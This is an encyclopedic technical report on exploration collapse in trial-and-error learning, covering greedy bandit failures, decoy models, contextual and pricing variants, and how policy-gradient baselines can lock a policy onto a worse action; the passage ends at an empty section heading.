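# Exploration collapse when a policy learns only from data it chose to generate

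## How a learner that chooses its own data can stop learning

Exploration collapse is a failure of trial-and-error learning in which a learner's past choices make it so unlikely to try alternatives that it stops getting evidence that would correct its mistakes. It can occur in any system that both picks actions and learns from their results, such as a news site that ranks headlines by the clicks they have earned, a clinic that prescribes whichever drug has worked best so far, or a language model that trains on its own answers. In each case, an option that starts badly, perhaps only through bad luck, may drop out of use, and then no new results come in to correct the early estimate.

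Exploration collapse is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and receiving a numerical score called the reward. Most of the theory starts from a simple model called the bandit problem.

### The bandit problem and its vocabulary

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the option it chose. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", so the options are usually called "arms". The standard version (Slivkins, 2019, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*) has K arms and T rounds, and each arm has a fixed distribution of rewards between 0 and 1 that the learner does not know. In each round, the learner picks an arm and receives a random reward from that arm's distribution. On the news site, the arms are headlines, and the reward is 1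 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise.

Regret is the reward lost, summed over rounds, compared with always choosing the best arm:

R(T) = μ\* · T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

Here μ(a) is the average reward of arm a, μ\* is the highest of these averages, and a₁ to a_T are the arms chosen in rounds 1 to T. Regret is linear if it grows in proportion to T, which means the average loss per round stays constant. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

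A policy is the rule, usually a set of probabilities, by which a learner chooses its next action. One of the simplest is the greedy rule, which always chooses the arm with the highest average reward so far and never explores deliberately. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, give good reasons for using it, noting that exploration burdens the present user to benefit later ones and complicates the engineering. A platform also cannot force people to try something unfamiliar when they make their own choices, as shoppers reading product reviews do.

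Programs that adjust their probabilities gradually often use a softmax policy. Each action a has a score θ(a), and the policy turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / Σ_b exp(θ(b))

A higher score gives a higher probability, and no probability ever reaches exactly zero. After each action, the training rule subtracts a reference value, the baseline, from the reward to get the advantage, which is positive when the action did better than expected. A basic update raises the chosen action's score by the step size times the advantage times (1 − π(a)), and lowers every other action's score by the step size times the advantage times that action's probability.

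Suppose two actions have equal scores, so each has probability 0.5. The learner takes one of them and receives a reward of 1 against a baseline of 0.5, so the advantage is 0.5. With a step size of 1, the chosen action's score rises by 0.25, the other score falls by 0.25, and the probability of the chosen action goes from 0.50 to 0.62. The other action becomes less likely even though the learner observed nothing about it.

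An on-policy learner learns only from actions sampled from the policy it is updating. The greedy rule is not strictly on-policy, because it averages rewards over its whole history, but that history contains only actions it chose.

Policy entropy measures how spread out those choices are:

H(π) = −Σ_a π(a) ln π(a)

For two actions with probability 0.5 each, the entropy is about 0.69, the maximum for two actions. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it is about 0.06, and a policy that always takes the same action has an entropy of zero. Entropy doesn't depend on rewards, so it is the same whether the better or the worse action has probability 0.99.

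### The feedback loop

Learning from self-chosen data runs in a circle:

1. The learner chooses an action according to its current policy.
2. The choice produces a reward for that action and, in a bandit problem, no information about the others.
3. The reward changes the estimate for that action, or changes the probabilities of the policy directly.
4. The changed estimate or policy governs the next choice, and with it which data can arrive next.

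A learner observes no reward for an action it does not choose, so its estimate of that action's value stays the same, and it rejects the action again for the same reason.

In supervised learning, the learner's guesses do not affect which data it receives. A program learning to recognise animals, for example, trains on photographs that people have already labelled. If it mistakes a fox for a dog, it is still shown the correct label, and it still receives more photographs of foxes. The data can therefore correct any kind of wrong guess. In a bandit problem, the learner receives a score only for the answer it gave and never sees the right answer.

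Many real situations fall between the two, and Slivkins sorts them by how much a choice reveals about its alternatives. An investor who buys one stock each morning can still look up how all the others moved, which is full feedback. A shop that makes a sale at one price learns that the customer would also have bought at any lower price, which is partial feedback. The news site learns nothing about the headlines it did not show. The learner's past choices constrain its later ones most in this last situation, because they alone determine what it can know.

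### A worked example

A greedy rule chooses between two arms that pay 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 respectively, and otherwise pay 0. It starts by trying each arm once. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the better arm pays 0 and the worse arm pays 1. The rule then picks the worse arm, because its average is 1 and the better arm's is 0.

Once the worse arm has succeeded at least once, its average after n trials is at least 1/n, so it stays above zero no matter how many times the arm then fails. The better arm's average is exactly 0 and can't change without further trials, so the rule never tries that arm again. Slivkins and colleagues cite this pattern as the classic case of greedy failure, and their theorem extends it to a much wider class of problems.

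Each round on the worse arm loses 0.1 in reward on average. Since the unlucky opening has probability 0.2, expected regret is at least 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 a round, or about 200 over 10,000 rounds. Hardly any run loses about 200, though. A run that gets stuck on the worse arm from the start loses about 1,000, while a run in which the better arm succeeds and the worse arm fails in the two opening trials loses nothing afterwards.

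The figure of 0.02 is a lower bound because other openings can end badly too. The table lists all four openings, assuming a coin toss settles ties.

| Better arm pays | Worse arm pays | Probability | What the greedy rule does afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | Picks the worse arm for ever |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | Picks the better arm for ever |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | Picks at random until one arm pays, then keeps that arm for ever |
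| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | Switches when the current arm's average drops below the other's; can end on either arm |

When both arms start with a failure, the learner settles on whichever arm succeeds first. In each round while the arms are tied, the learner picks the better arm and succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and picks the worse arm and succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The worse arm therefore succeeds first with probability 0.25/0.55, or 5/11. Since both arms start with a failure with probability 0.2, this adds 0.2 × 5/11, or about 0.09, to the chance of losing the better arm for good, bringing the total to at least 0.29.

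A wider gap between the arms makes the accident rarer but more harmful. Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet (2021), in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, use arms that succeed with probability 0.9 and 0.1. The chance that the better arm fails and the worse arm succeeds on their first pulls is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, but the learner then loses an average of 0.8 in every later round. The expected loss from this opening is 0.008 a round, less than half the 0.02 of the closer pair. All of it comes from one run in a hundred, which loses about 8,000 over 10,000 rounds, so an average over a handful of runs could easily miss it.

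The learner would recover from the bad start if it had full feedback, meaning that it saw the rewards from both arms in every round. The averages would then move towards 0.6 and 0.5 whichever arm it picked. By the normal approximation, the chance that the worse arm still had the higher average after 1,000 rounds would be a few in a million.

### Why overestimates and underestimates fare differently

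In the unlucky opening, both estimates are wrong. The worse arm has an estimate of 1 and a true average of 0.5, while the better arm has an estimate of 0 and a true average of 0.6. The greedy rule chooses the worse arm because of the overestimate, and further trials pull its estimate down towards 0.5. Overestimates are corrected this way, but an underestimate persists because the rule doesn't choose the arm and so collects no new data on it.

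Underestimating the better arm can do lasting harm only if the estimate is below the level at which the worse arm's average settles. Had the better arm's estimate been 0.55 instead of 0, the worse arm's average would eventually have dropped below it while approaching 0.5, and the greedy rule would have gone back to the better arm. With an estimate of 0.45, the rule goes back only if a run of bad luck pulls the worse arm's average below 0.45, which may never happen.

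The same thing can happen even when rewards are not random. Slivkins describes people who choose in turn between two options, each seeing what earlier people got. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that everyone expects restaurant A to be worth 0.6 and restaurant B to be worth 0.5, but their true values are 0.55 and 0.9. The first diner picks A and reports 0.55. That still beats the 0.5 expected of B, so every later diner also picks A. Each diner chooses sensibly given the evidence, but nobody discovers that B is worth 0.9. The underestimate of B comes from the diners' initial expectations, rather than from a single unlucky trial, as in the two-arm example.

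The asymmetry also biases the learner's records. The learner drops options because of poor early results, so their recorded averages tend to be too low. In the worked example, the recorded average is 0 for an arm whose true average reward is 0.6. An analyst who compared the two arms from that log would repeat the learner's mistake, and a larger log would not help because all the extra entries would come from the other arm.

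### Permanent lock-in, practical lock-in and harmless narrowing

A policy that has stopped trying alternatives may be wrong permanently, wrong for as long as anyone will run it, or not wrong at all. Discussions of the subject often fail to distinguish these cases.

Permanent lock-in means that the learner has a positive probability of never choosing the better option again. This can happen with the greedy rule in the worked example. It can also happen with a softmax policy if the probability of choosing the better option falls fast enough, even though it never reaches zero. For example, if the chance of trying the better option in round t is 1/t², the chances for all rounds after the hundredth add up to less than 0.01, so the probability that the learner never tries it again after that round is above 0.99.

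In practical lock-in, the learner would eventually return to the better option, but not within the length of the run, so for its users the result is the same as permanent lock-in. For example, a policy that chooses the better option with a constant probability of one in a million per round would try it infinitely often over unlimited time, but has only about a 1 per cent chance of trying it at all in 10,000 rounds.

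Narrowing is harmless when the policy concentrates on the best option. In the worked example, the greedy rule does this immediately in 30 per cent of runs. Any successful learner has to do it at some point, because a policy that stays spread out keeps choosing inferior options. Narrowing onto a near-best option can be nearly as good. Jedor and colleagues show in simulations with many arms that the greedy rule soon settles on a near-best arm, while a standard exploring rule is still working through its early trials. The greedy rule then has lower regret over short horizons, although it may never have identified the best arm.

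The learner's own log may not distinguish the harmful cases from the harmless one. Suppose two learners each run for 10,000 rounds and try one arm 9,999 times, with an average of 0.5 in the first log and 0.6 in the second. Each log also contains a single failed trial of the other arm. If the arms' true averages are 0.5 and 0.6, the first learner has abandoned the better arm and the second has kept it. But in both logs the policy entropy is zero, and one failure is very weak evidence about the abandoned arm. Telling the cases apart requires trying that arm or knowing its value from another source.

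### What each kind of evidence can establish

Only a proof can establish permanent lock-in, because it specifies the true averages by assumption and can cover infinitely many rounds. Proofs are less useful for judging the size of the effect. Slivkins and colleagues prove that the greedy rule gets stuck with positive probability, but they add that this probability may be very small. Long-run rates can also have little bearing on practice. For one class of problems with a continuum of options, Jedor and colleagues compared the greedy rule's guaranteed regret with that of an algorithm whose guarantee is better in the long run. The greedy rule's guaranteed regret was lower until roughly 10⁴⁶ rounds.

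In a controlled experiment, the experimenter sets the rewards and so knows whether a learner has narrowed onto the right option. The experimenter can also change one thing at a time, such as the amount of exploration, and repeat the run often enough to catch rare failures. Such experiments can demonstrate practical lock-in, though usually in small, artificial tasks. Slivkins and colleagues describe mixed results from large-scale experiments with the greedy rule, with exploration necessary in some settings and the greedy rule doing well without it in others.

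Training runs of reasoning models (language models trained to work through problems step by step) provide evidence at the scale of systems in use. Researchers can record policy entropy at every training step, and a fall in entropy directly shows that the policy is narrowing. The fall alone does not show harm, because entropy also falls when a model concentrates on correct answers. To find out whether the model has lost anything, researchers have to draw many more samples from it, or compare it with an earlier version or with a run under different settings. These runs are expensive, so researchers seldom repeat them.

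Field data from recommendation, hiring and medicine show what happens to people when an organisation learns from its own decisions, but they lack the evidence needed most, which is what would have happened had the organisation chosen differently. An employer has no performance record for an applicant it turned down, and a hospital does not observe how a patient would have responded to a drug it withheld. A low hiring rate for some group could therefore reflect either lock-in or a correct judgement, and more records of the same kind would not settle which. Researchers can separate the two if the organisation made some of its choices at random, or if its rule changed for reasons unconnected with the people concerned.

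## Proofs about always picking the option that looks best

The greedy rule can permanently abandon the better arm when the arms are unrelated, as in the example with success rates of 0.6 and 0.5. But many learners know something about how their options are related. A shop knows that a higher price sells fewer units, and a news site may know that similar headlines attract similar numbers of clicks. Results for one option then carry information about others, including those the learner has stopped trying, and can sometimes correct a mistaken low estimate. Slivkins and colleagues proved exactly when this is enough to keep the greedy rule from failing.

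### Decoys and self-identifiability

In the basic setting, the learner has a finite list of candidate models. Each model f assigns an average reward f(a) between 0 and 1 to every arm a, and has a single best arm. One model on the list, f\*, is true, but the learner does not know which. Rewards are normally distributed around the true averages with variance 1.

The learner starts with some warm-up data that it did not choose. In each later round, the greedy rule finds the model with the smallest total squared error on the data so far and picks that model's best arm. If the learner has tried arm a N(a) times, with an average reward of r̄(a), the best-fitting model is the one that minimises

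Σ_a N(a) · (r̄(a) − f(a))²

A decoy is a false model that predicts correctly for the arm it recommends, although another arm is really better. In symbols, f_dec is a decoy if its best arm, a_dec, satisfies

f_dec(a_dec) = f\*(a_dec) < f\*(a\*)

where a\* is the truly best arm. A learner that follows a decoy gets the average reward it expected, so its results never count against the model.

Every decoy underestimates the best arm, a\*, because it ranks a\* below a_dec and gives a_dec its true value, which is less than the true value of a\*. A model that recommends an arm only because it overestimates that arm cannot be a decoy.

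Self-identifiability is the opposite condition. A problem is self-identifiable if knowing the exact average reward of any inferior arm is enough to tell that the arm is inferior, because every model on the list that gives the arm that average also ranks some other arm above it. For example, a problem with two arms is self-identifiable if their average rewards must add up to 1.1. A learner that finds that arm 2 averages 0.5 can work out that arm 1 averages 0.6 without trying it.

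A problem is self-identifiable exactly when it has no decoy. If there is a decoy, then an inferior arm has its correct value under that model and is also the model's best arm, so the problem is not self-identifiable. Conversely, if a problem is not self-identifiable, there is a model under which some inferior arm has its correct value and is the best arm, and that model is a decoy.

### A worked example with one rival model

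Suppose arm 1 truly pays 0.6 on average and arm 2 pays 0.5, and the learner's list contains the truth and one rival. The table shows two possible rivals.

| Model | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Recommended arm | Correct about that arm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.6 | 0.5 | Arm 1 | Yes |
| Rival that is a decoy | 0.4 | 0.5 | Arm 2 | Yes |
| Rival that is not a decoy | 0.4 | 0.7 | Arm 2 | No, arm 2 pays 0.5 |

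With the decoy on the list, both models predict 0.5 for arm 2, so rewards from arm 2 add the same error to both, and only arm 1's average reward determines which fits better. The decoy does whenever that average is below 0.5, the midpoint between 0.6 and 0.4. The greedy rule then picks arm 2, and because arm 1's average no longer changes, it never picks arm 1 again. A single first sample of arm 1 falls below 0.5 with probability about 0.46, because 0.5 is only a tenth of a standard deviation below the mean.

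Even after a better first sample, the greedy rule can still abandon arm 1, because it stops sampling that arm as soon as the arm's average falls below 0.5. A standard formula for random walks gives a probability of about 0.13 that the average never falls below 0.5. The rule therefore settles permanently on the worse arm in about 87 per cent of runs, and loses 0.1 a round from then on.

Arm 2 also looks best under the rival (0.4, 0.7), but the rival predicts 0.7 for that arm when its mean reward is 0.5. If arm 1's first sample is 0, the squared error from that sample is 0.36 for the true model and 0.16 for the rival, so the rival's error is 0.20 lower. Each reward from arm 2 then adds 0.04 more, on average, to the rival's error than to the true model's. Eventually the true model has the lower total error, and the rule goes back to arm 1.

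These two models differ by 0.2 on both arms, so evidence builds up at the same rate whichever arm the rule picks. Over an unlimited run, the greedy rule picks the worse arm about 49 times on average, for a total expected regret of about 5.

### The theorem and the two events in its proof

The general bounds depend on a gap, Γ(f), which is the smallest non-zero difference between model f and any other model on the list, taken over all arms. In both versions of the example, the gap is 0.2. For K arms and T₀ warm-up rounds, Slivkins and colleagues prove the following:

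- Without a decoy, expected regret after t rounds is at most T₀ + (K/Γ(f\*))² · O(log t), where O(log t) stands for at most a constant times the logarithm of t. This holds for any warm-up data.
- With a decoy and one warm-up sample of each arm, there is a probability p > 0 that the greedy rule picks the decoy arm in every later round. This probability is at least exp(−O(K/Γ(f_dec)²)), and expected regret is at least (t − T₀) · p · (f\*(a\*) − f\*(a_dec)), which is linear in t.

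When there is no decoy, the proof starts with an inferior arm that the rule has already picked on the order of (K/Γ(f\*)²) · log t times. The arm's average is then very likely to be close to its true value, so any model that assigns the arm the wrong value has accumulated more error than the true model. The best-fitting model therefore assigns the arm the correct value and, by self-identifiability, ranks another arm higher, so the rule does not pick the inferior arm again.

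For the case with a decoy, the proof describes two events that together trap the learner:

1. Each arm other than the decoy arm gives a warm-up reward within Γ(f_dec)/2 of the decoy's prediction for it.
2. The decoy arm's average stays within Γ(f_dec)/2 of its true value in every round after the warm-up.

If both events happen, the decoy fits every arm at least as well as any other model, and fits at least one arm better, so the greedy rule picks the decoy arm. This adds data only on the decoy arm, where event 2 keeps the average close to the decoy's prediction, so the same comparison holds in every later round. The events concern different arms, so they are independent. Each has a positive probability, so the probability that both happen is also positive.

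The two events are sufficient for failure but far from necessary, so the proof guarantees only a very small probability of failure. In the worked example, event 1 requires arm 1's first sample to lie between 0.3 and 0.5, which has probability about 0.08. Event 2 has a probability below one in 10,000, even though arm 2's average doesn't affect the outcome in this example. The true probability of failure is 0.87, but the general formula gives exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²², if its unspecified constant is 1.

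The greedy rule's successes are also weak evidence in its favor, because it succeeds in self-identifiable problems, where almost any sensible rule would. Slivkins and colleagues show that regret in these problems is sublinear for any algorithm that stops picking an arm once the data establish, with high confidence, the arm's expected reward and that another arm is better.

### How common decoys are

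Slivkins and colleagues prove that decoys exist for almost all instances of several standard bandit problems. They construct the decoys in versions of the problems where arms and parameters take finitely many values. The exceptions are mainly near the edges of the allowed parameter range.

In a linear bandit, each arm is a list of numbers, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. Suppose the true weights are 0.5 and 0.2, and each of an arm's two numbers can be 1 or −1. The best arm is (1, 1), with an average reward of 0.7, while (1, −1) has an average reward of 0.3. A model with weights 0.2 and −0.1 is a decoy because it predicts the highest reward for (1, −1), correctly at 0.3, and only 0.1 for the best arm.

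In a Lipschitz bandit, the only assumption is that similar arms have similar rewards, with a known limit on how fast rewards can change from one arm to another. Any inferior arm with a positive reward can then be a decoy arm. The decoy matches the true reward at this arm, and its predicted reward falls in every direction from there, as steeply as the limit allows, until it reaches zero.

In a polynomial bandit, the arms are numbers, and the average reward is a polynomial function of the arm. If the curve is a parabola with a peak, shifting a copy sideways and lowering it until its peak lies on the true curve produces a decoy. The learner loses little reward to a decoy made with a short shift, because the true curve is nearly flat around its peak. Longer shifts also produce decoys, as long as the copy's peak stays at or above zero, and the learner loses more reward to these.

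Slivkins and colleagues prove that the greedy rule can also get stuck when the list of models is infinite, provided there are finitely many arms and every model sufficiently close to the decoy is also on the list. The best-fitting model may then keep changing forever while the chosen arm stays the same.

Extra feedback can rule out decoys. If the learner sees more than the reward, such as the sales of each product in a shop, a decoy has to match the full distribution of everything the learner observes under the recommended policy. With this wider definition, the same division between success and failure also holds for reinforcement learning in which each trial is a sequence of actions.

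### Sharper failure probabilities for unrelated arms

*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) considers two arms that pay 0 or 1 and carry no information about each other, with N₀ warm-up samples of each. It finds much larger failure probabilities than the simplest argument gives. That argument requires every warm-up trial of the better arm to fail. If that arm succeeds 60 per cent of the time and N₀ is 20, the chance is 0.4²⁰, or about one in 90 million, which might suggest that a little warm-up data solves the problem.

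Their bound shows that it does not. Writing Δ for the difference between the two true averages, the probability that the greedy rule never picks the better arm is at least of the order of

(1/√N₀) · exp(−O(N₀Δ²))

When Δ is no larger than about 1/√N₀, the exponential factor makes little difference and the bound falls only as 1/√N₀, so quadrupling the warm-up data halves the bound. For N₀ = 20, 1/√N₀ is about 0.22, which must still be multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The exponential factor dominates only when there is enough warm-up data to tell the arms apart reliably.

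The proof again combines two independent events. It uses a threshold about 1/√N₀ below the worse arm's true average. An average of N₀ trials typically misses its true value by about this much, so if the arms are close, the better arm's warm-up average has a fair chance of falling clearly below the threshold. The worse arm's average stays above the threshold forever with a probability proportional to the distance between the threshold and that arm's true average. The product of the two probabilities is of order 1/√N₀.

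Banihashem and colleagues prove that the result extends to rules that are not quite greedy. Such a rule may score each arm anywhere within √(η/n) of its average after n trials, where η is fixed. It fails with probability at least exp(−O(η)), so its regret is still linear. Optimistic rules avoid linear regret by letting η grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Pessimistic rules, which score each arm at the lower end of its range, have essentially the same lower bound on failure probability as the greedy rule.

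Banihashem and colleagues also treat a learner that starts with correct prior beliefs, updates them properly, and always picks the arm with the highest expected reward. If it initially expects 0.6 from arm 1 and 0.5 from arm 2, it never tries arm 2 with probability at least 0.1, the difference between the two expectations. The proof is short:

1. Let Z be the expected advantage of arm 1 over arm 2, given the evidence so far. It starts at 0.1.
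2. Correct updating can move Z up or down in a particular run, but its average over all possible runs stays at 0.1. This remains true if each run stops at the moment when the learner first tries arm 2.
3. The learner tries arm 2 only when Z has fallen to zero or below, so runs in which it does so contribute nothing positive to the average.
4. Runs in which it never tries arm 2 must therefore supply at least the whole 0.1. Since Z cannot exceed 1, these runs have a total probability of at least 0.1.

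Never trying arm 2 does no harm if arm 2 is worse. But if the prior gives arm 2 a real chance of being very good whatever arm 1 is worth, expected regret grows linearly with the number of rounds. The learner fails because it ignores the value of information for later rounds, not because it makes a statistical error.

Adding arms can make failure more likely. With one good arm and many slightly worse ones, the learner has more worse arms to get stuck on, and the lower bound on the failure probability grows in proportion to their number until it reaches one half. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes failure with positive probability as typical for bandits with any fixed number of arms.

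### Where varied cases do the exploring

The greedy rule can do well when the cases vary. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a description of each case, called the context, before it chooses. For example, a doctor sees a patient's age and test results before prescribing a drug. If one drug looks better for some patients and another looks better for the rest, a doctor who always prescribes the drug that looks best for each patient still collects data on both.

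In a simple example, each patient has a trait x that is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the benefit of each drug is x times an unknown number. The drug that looks better for patients with x = 1 looks worse for patients with x = −1. Each drug therefore goes to about half the patients, however wrong the current estimates are, and the data from both drugs correct the errors.

The general condition is "covariate diversity", which Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, state for rewards that are linear in the context. For a random context vector X, there must be a constant λ₀ > 0 such that, for every vector u, the smallest eigenvalue of

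E[X Xᵀ · 1{X·u ≥ 0}]

is at least λ₀. The vector u stands for the difference between the estimated parameters of two arms, and the indicator 1{X·u ≥ 0} selects the people whom the greedy rule would then assign to one of them. The condition requires these people to differ from each other in every direction, so that their results reveal all of that arm's parameters. With two arms, the greedy rule then has regret that grows at the best possible rate. Under a further standard condition on how many people fall close to the dividing line between the arms, that rate is logarithmic.

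Covariate diversity is a strong requirement. Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues point out in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm* (2018) that it implies every linear decision rule assigns some minimum share of people to each arm. The requirement fails if one drug can look better for everyone, which can happen whenever the model includes a constant term for a drug's overall benefit. Without covariate diversity, or with more than two arms, Bastani and colleagues prove only that the greedy rule finds the optimal policy with some probability, and it may have linear regret in the remaining runs.

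Kannan and colleagues use a weaker condition. An adversary chooses the contexts, and random noise with standard deviation σ then slightly alters every coordinate. They prove different results for two versions of the problem:

- If all arms share a single set of d unknown parameters, the greedy rule needs no warm-up data. Its regret over T rounds is at most of the order of √(Td)/σ², apart from logarithmic factors.
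- If each arm has its own parameters, the rule needs a warm-up whose size depends on σ and the parameters but not on T. With too little warm-up data, regret can be linear with constant probability, even in simple fixed examples.

The difference arises because a result from one arm improves the estimates for the others only when the arms share parameters. If each arm has its own parameters, the learner may avoid an arm with a low estimate in cases where that arm would do best, and results from other arms can't correct the estimate.

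Decoys explain both outcomes. In a contextual problem, a decoy must be right about the reward of the arm it recommends in every context. For linear rewards with shared parameters, Slivkins and colleagues prove that no decoy exists if each arm's contexts vary, even slightly, in every direction and independently of the other arms' contexts. Decoys can exist if the contexts are confined to fewer directions. If the learner assumes only that similar cases have similar rewards, decoys exist for almost all instances, however varied the contexts are. Varied contexts therefore help only when the learner can use a result from one kind of case to draw precise conclusions about very different cases.

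Real data often seem to provide enough variety. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison by Bietti and colleagues (2018) in which the greedy rule had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets.

### Very many good arms

The greedy rule can also succeed when so many arms are nearly optimal that losing the best one hardly matters. Bayati and colleagues (2020) and Jedor and colleagues proved results of this kind. Banihashem and colleagues describe one case, where regret is sublinear when the arms' true averages are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the number of arms is much larger than √T (for 10,000 rounds, many more than 100 arms).

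The greedy rule probably drops some excellent arms by accident, but with so many available, it is likely to find another that keeps performing well. This does not contradict the failure theorems, which assume a fixed number of arms and a run that continues forever. In that setting, a constant loss per round can remain, although it may be small.

### Incomplete learning in pricing and control

Economists and control engineers studied the same problem long before the general theorem. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) traces the link between pricing and bandits to Rothschild's 1974 work, in which each price is an arm and its reward is the expected revenue. McLennan later showed that a seller may never learn the best price even if it can choose from a continuous range of prices. In this literature, permanent lock-in is usually called "incomplete learning".

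A shop that always charges the price it thinks is best may never discover that its demand estimate is wrong. Suppose true daily sales at price p are 90 − 10p. The best price is then $4.50, which sells 45 units and brings in $202.50. The shop believes that sales are 120 − 20p, so it charges $3 and expects to sell 60 units. True sales at $3 are also 90 − 30 = 60. Because sales match its prediction, the shop keeps the price at $3 and earns $180 a day. It never finds out that it would sell 45 units at $4.50 instead of the 30 its model predicts. Bastani and colleagues note that writers on pricing call a price where the greedy rule can get stuck in this way an "uninformative price".

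Harrison and colleagues (2012) and den Boer and Zwart (2014) proved such failures for pricing when demand is linear in price. Lai and Robbins (1982) had already found one in adaptive control, where a controller sets an input to steer an output and estimates the relation between them from its own past inputs. If the input settles at one value, the controller cannot learn from the data how the output would respond to another. According to Banihashem and colleagues, these proofs show only that the probability of failure is positive, and they cover a greedy rule that starts from just one or two samples.

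Extra knowledge removes the trap in pricing, as it does in other bandit problems. *On Dynamic Pricing with Covariates* (2021) shows that a seller who already knows how strongly sales respond to price doesn't need to experiment with prices. In the example, a shop that knew each extra dollar reduced sales by 10 could work out the true demand curve, 90 − 10p, after seeing 60 sales at $3.

Changing circumstances can have a similar effect. A seller with limited stock has reason to change its price as the stock runs down, and these changes reveal how demand responds to price. *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026) cites a proof by den Boer and Zwart (2015) that, for this reason, a slightly modified greedy policy learns successfully when the selling season repeats. The 2026 paper also finds the trap in online advertising, where a retailer that bids zero for an advertisement learns nothing about clicks,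 so a low estimate of their value can persist. This trap is easier to escape than the one in pricing because any positive bid provides information, whereas a seller setting prices has to move away from the price that looks best.

### What the proofs leave out

All the failure theorems for bandits described here assume that each arm's average reward stays the same. If the averages change, a learner can be right to drop an arm that averages 0.4 but miss its later rise to 0.9 because it no longer tries that arm. Change can also help the greedy rule, as it does for the seller whose stock runs down, so the theorems do not show whether the rule does better or worse when conditions change.

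The decoy theorem also assumes that the true model is on the learner's list. Suppose the truth is (0.6, 0.5), but the list contains only (0.4, 0.45) and (0.9, 0.3). The model (0.4, 0.45) is closer to the truth on both arms, so the learner settles on it in the long run, however much data it collects on each. Under that model, arm 2 looks better, although arm 1 is actually better. Forced trials of arm 1 would not help, because the error comes from the list of models and not from missing data. A real system that keeps choosing an inferior option may have this problem, exploration collapse, or both.

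The decoy theorem assumes that the learner finds the best-fitting model exactly in every round. Slivkins and colleagues leave open what happens when the fit is approximate. Their theorem also does not cover a softmax policy that adjusts its probabilities after each reward, because such a policy does not store averages or fit a model of the rewards.

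## Proofs about policies trained by gradient steps on their own samples

A softmax policy trained by gradient steps can stop exploring even though it has no stored estimates to get stuck on, because each reward changes the probabilities from which it samples its next action. Whether it then keeps choosing the same action forever depends largely on how big the steps remain once that action has almost all the probability.

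### The update and its baseline

The basic softmax update from the start of the report is the ordinary form of policy gradient. After sampling an action a, it changes the scores by the step size α times the advantage (the reward r minus the baseline b) times the gradient of ln π(a). This gradient is the direction of change in the scores that increases the probability of a fastest. For a softmax policy, its entry is 1 − π(a) for the sampled action and −π(c) for any other action c.

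The baseline does not affect the average step, provided it does not depend on the action just sampled. Averaged over actions, the gradient of ln π(a) is

Σ_a π(a) · ∇ ln π(a) = Σ_a ∇π(a) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The baseline multiplies this zero. Researchers have therefore mostly used baselines to reduce variance, the random scatter of individual steps around their average.

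Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beyond variance reduction* that the baseline can also determine which action the policy ends up with. If the baseline is lower than every reward, every advantage is positive, so any action the policy samples becomes more likely, even a bad one. They call this behaviour committal. With a high baseline, most advantages are negative, so the policy tends to make the action it just took less likely and keeps sampling others.

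A baseline can be low by accident. Adding 1 to every reward has the same effect as subtracting 1 from the baseline, so a learner with no baseline and only positive rewards makes only committal updates.

### Dividing by the action's probability

Natural policy gradient is a variant that divides the step by the probability of the sampled action:

θ(a) ← θ(a) + α · (r − b) / π(a)

The other scores stay the same. The policy samples an action with probability 0.01 once in a hundred rounds on average, but dividing by 0.01 makes the step a hundred times larger, so the action's score rises at the same average rate as if the policy sampled it every round.

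This is a great advantage when the update uses exact average rewards instead of samples. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) shows that the shortfall from the best reward then shrinks exponentially under natural policy gradient, but only in proportion to 1/t under the ordinary update, where t is the number of updates. The paper describes natural policy gradient as the prototype for TRPO and PPO, two widely used training algorithms.

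The two updates differ most when the policy is nearly certain. Suppose an action has probability 0.99, the advantage is 1 and the step size is 1. The ordinary update raises the action's score by 0.01, while the natural update raises it by about 1.01. A policy learning from samples with the natural update can therefore keep moving quickly towards an action it already takes almost every time.

### Two baselines with equal variance

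Chung and colleagues used the fact that variance is quadratic in the baseline to separate the baseline's effect from that of variance. If b\* is the baseline with the lowest variance, then b\* + ½ and b\* − ½ have equal variance, so both would produce the same behaviour if only variance mattered.

They tested this with natural policy gradient on three arms that always pay 1, 0.7 and 0. The starting scores were 0, 3 and 5, which gave the best arm a probability of about 0.6 per cent and the worst arm about 88 per cent. They plotted 15 runs for each baseline:

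- With b\* − ½, the policies quickly settled on a single arm, and some settled on the one that pays 0.7.
- With b\* + ½, every run reached the best arm, though possibly more slowly.
- With b\* itself, some runs again ended on the arm that pays 0.7.
- With the policy's current average reward as the baseline, which is the usual choice in practice, every run reached the best arm.

The baseline b\* fails because of how it weights the rewards. For natural policy gradient, it averages the rewards with weights 1/π(a), so rare actions dominate it. Suppose the three arms have probabilities 0.1, 0.85 and 0.05. The arm that pays 0 then has the largest weight, and b\* is about 0.35. Each pull of the arm that pays 0.7 therefore has an advantage of about 0.35, which makes that arm even more likely.

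Chung and colleagues prove that with b\*, the policy has a positive probability of converging to a worse arm in this problem, whereas a different baseline with higher variance guarantees convergence to the best arm. Any fixed baseline between 0.7 and 1 would work here, because only the best arm would have a positive advantage, so every update would raise its probability, whichever arm the policy sampled. But choosing such a baseline requires knowing roughly the rewards of the two best arms.

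### A worked case of permanent lock-in

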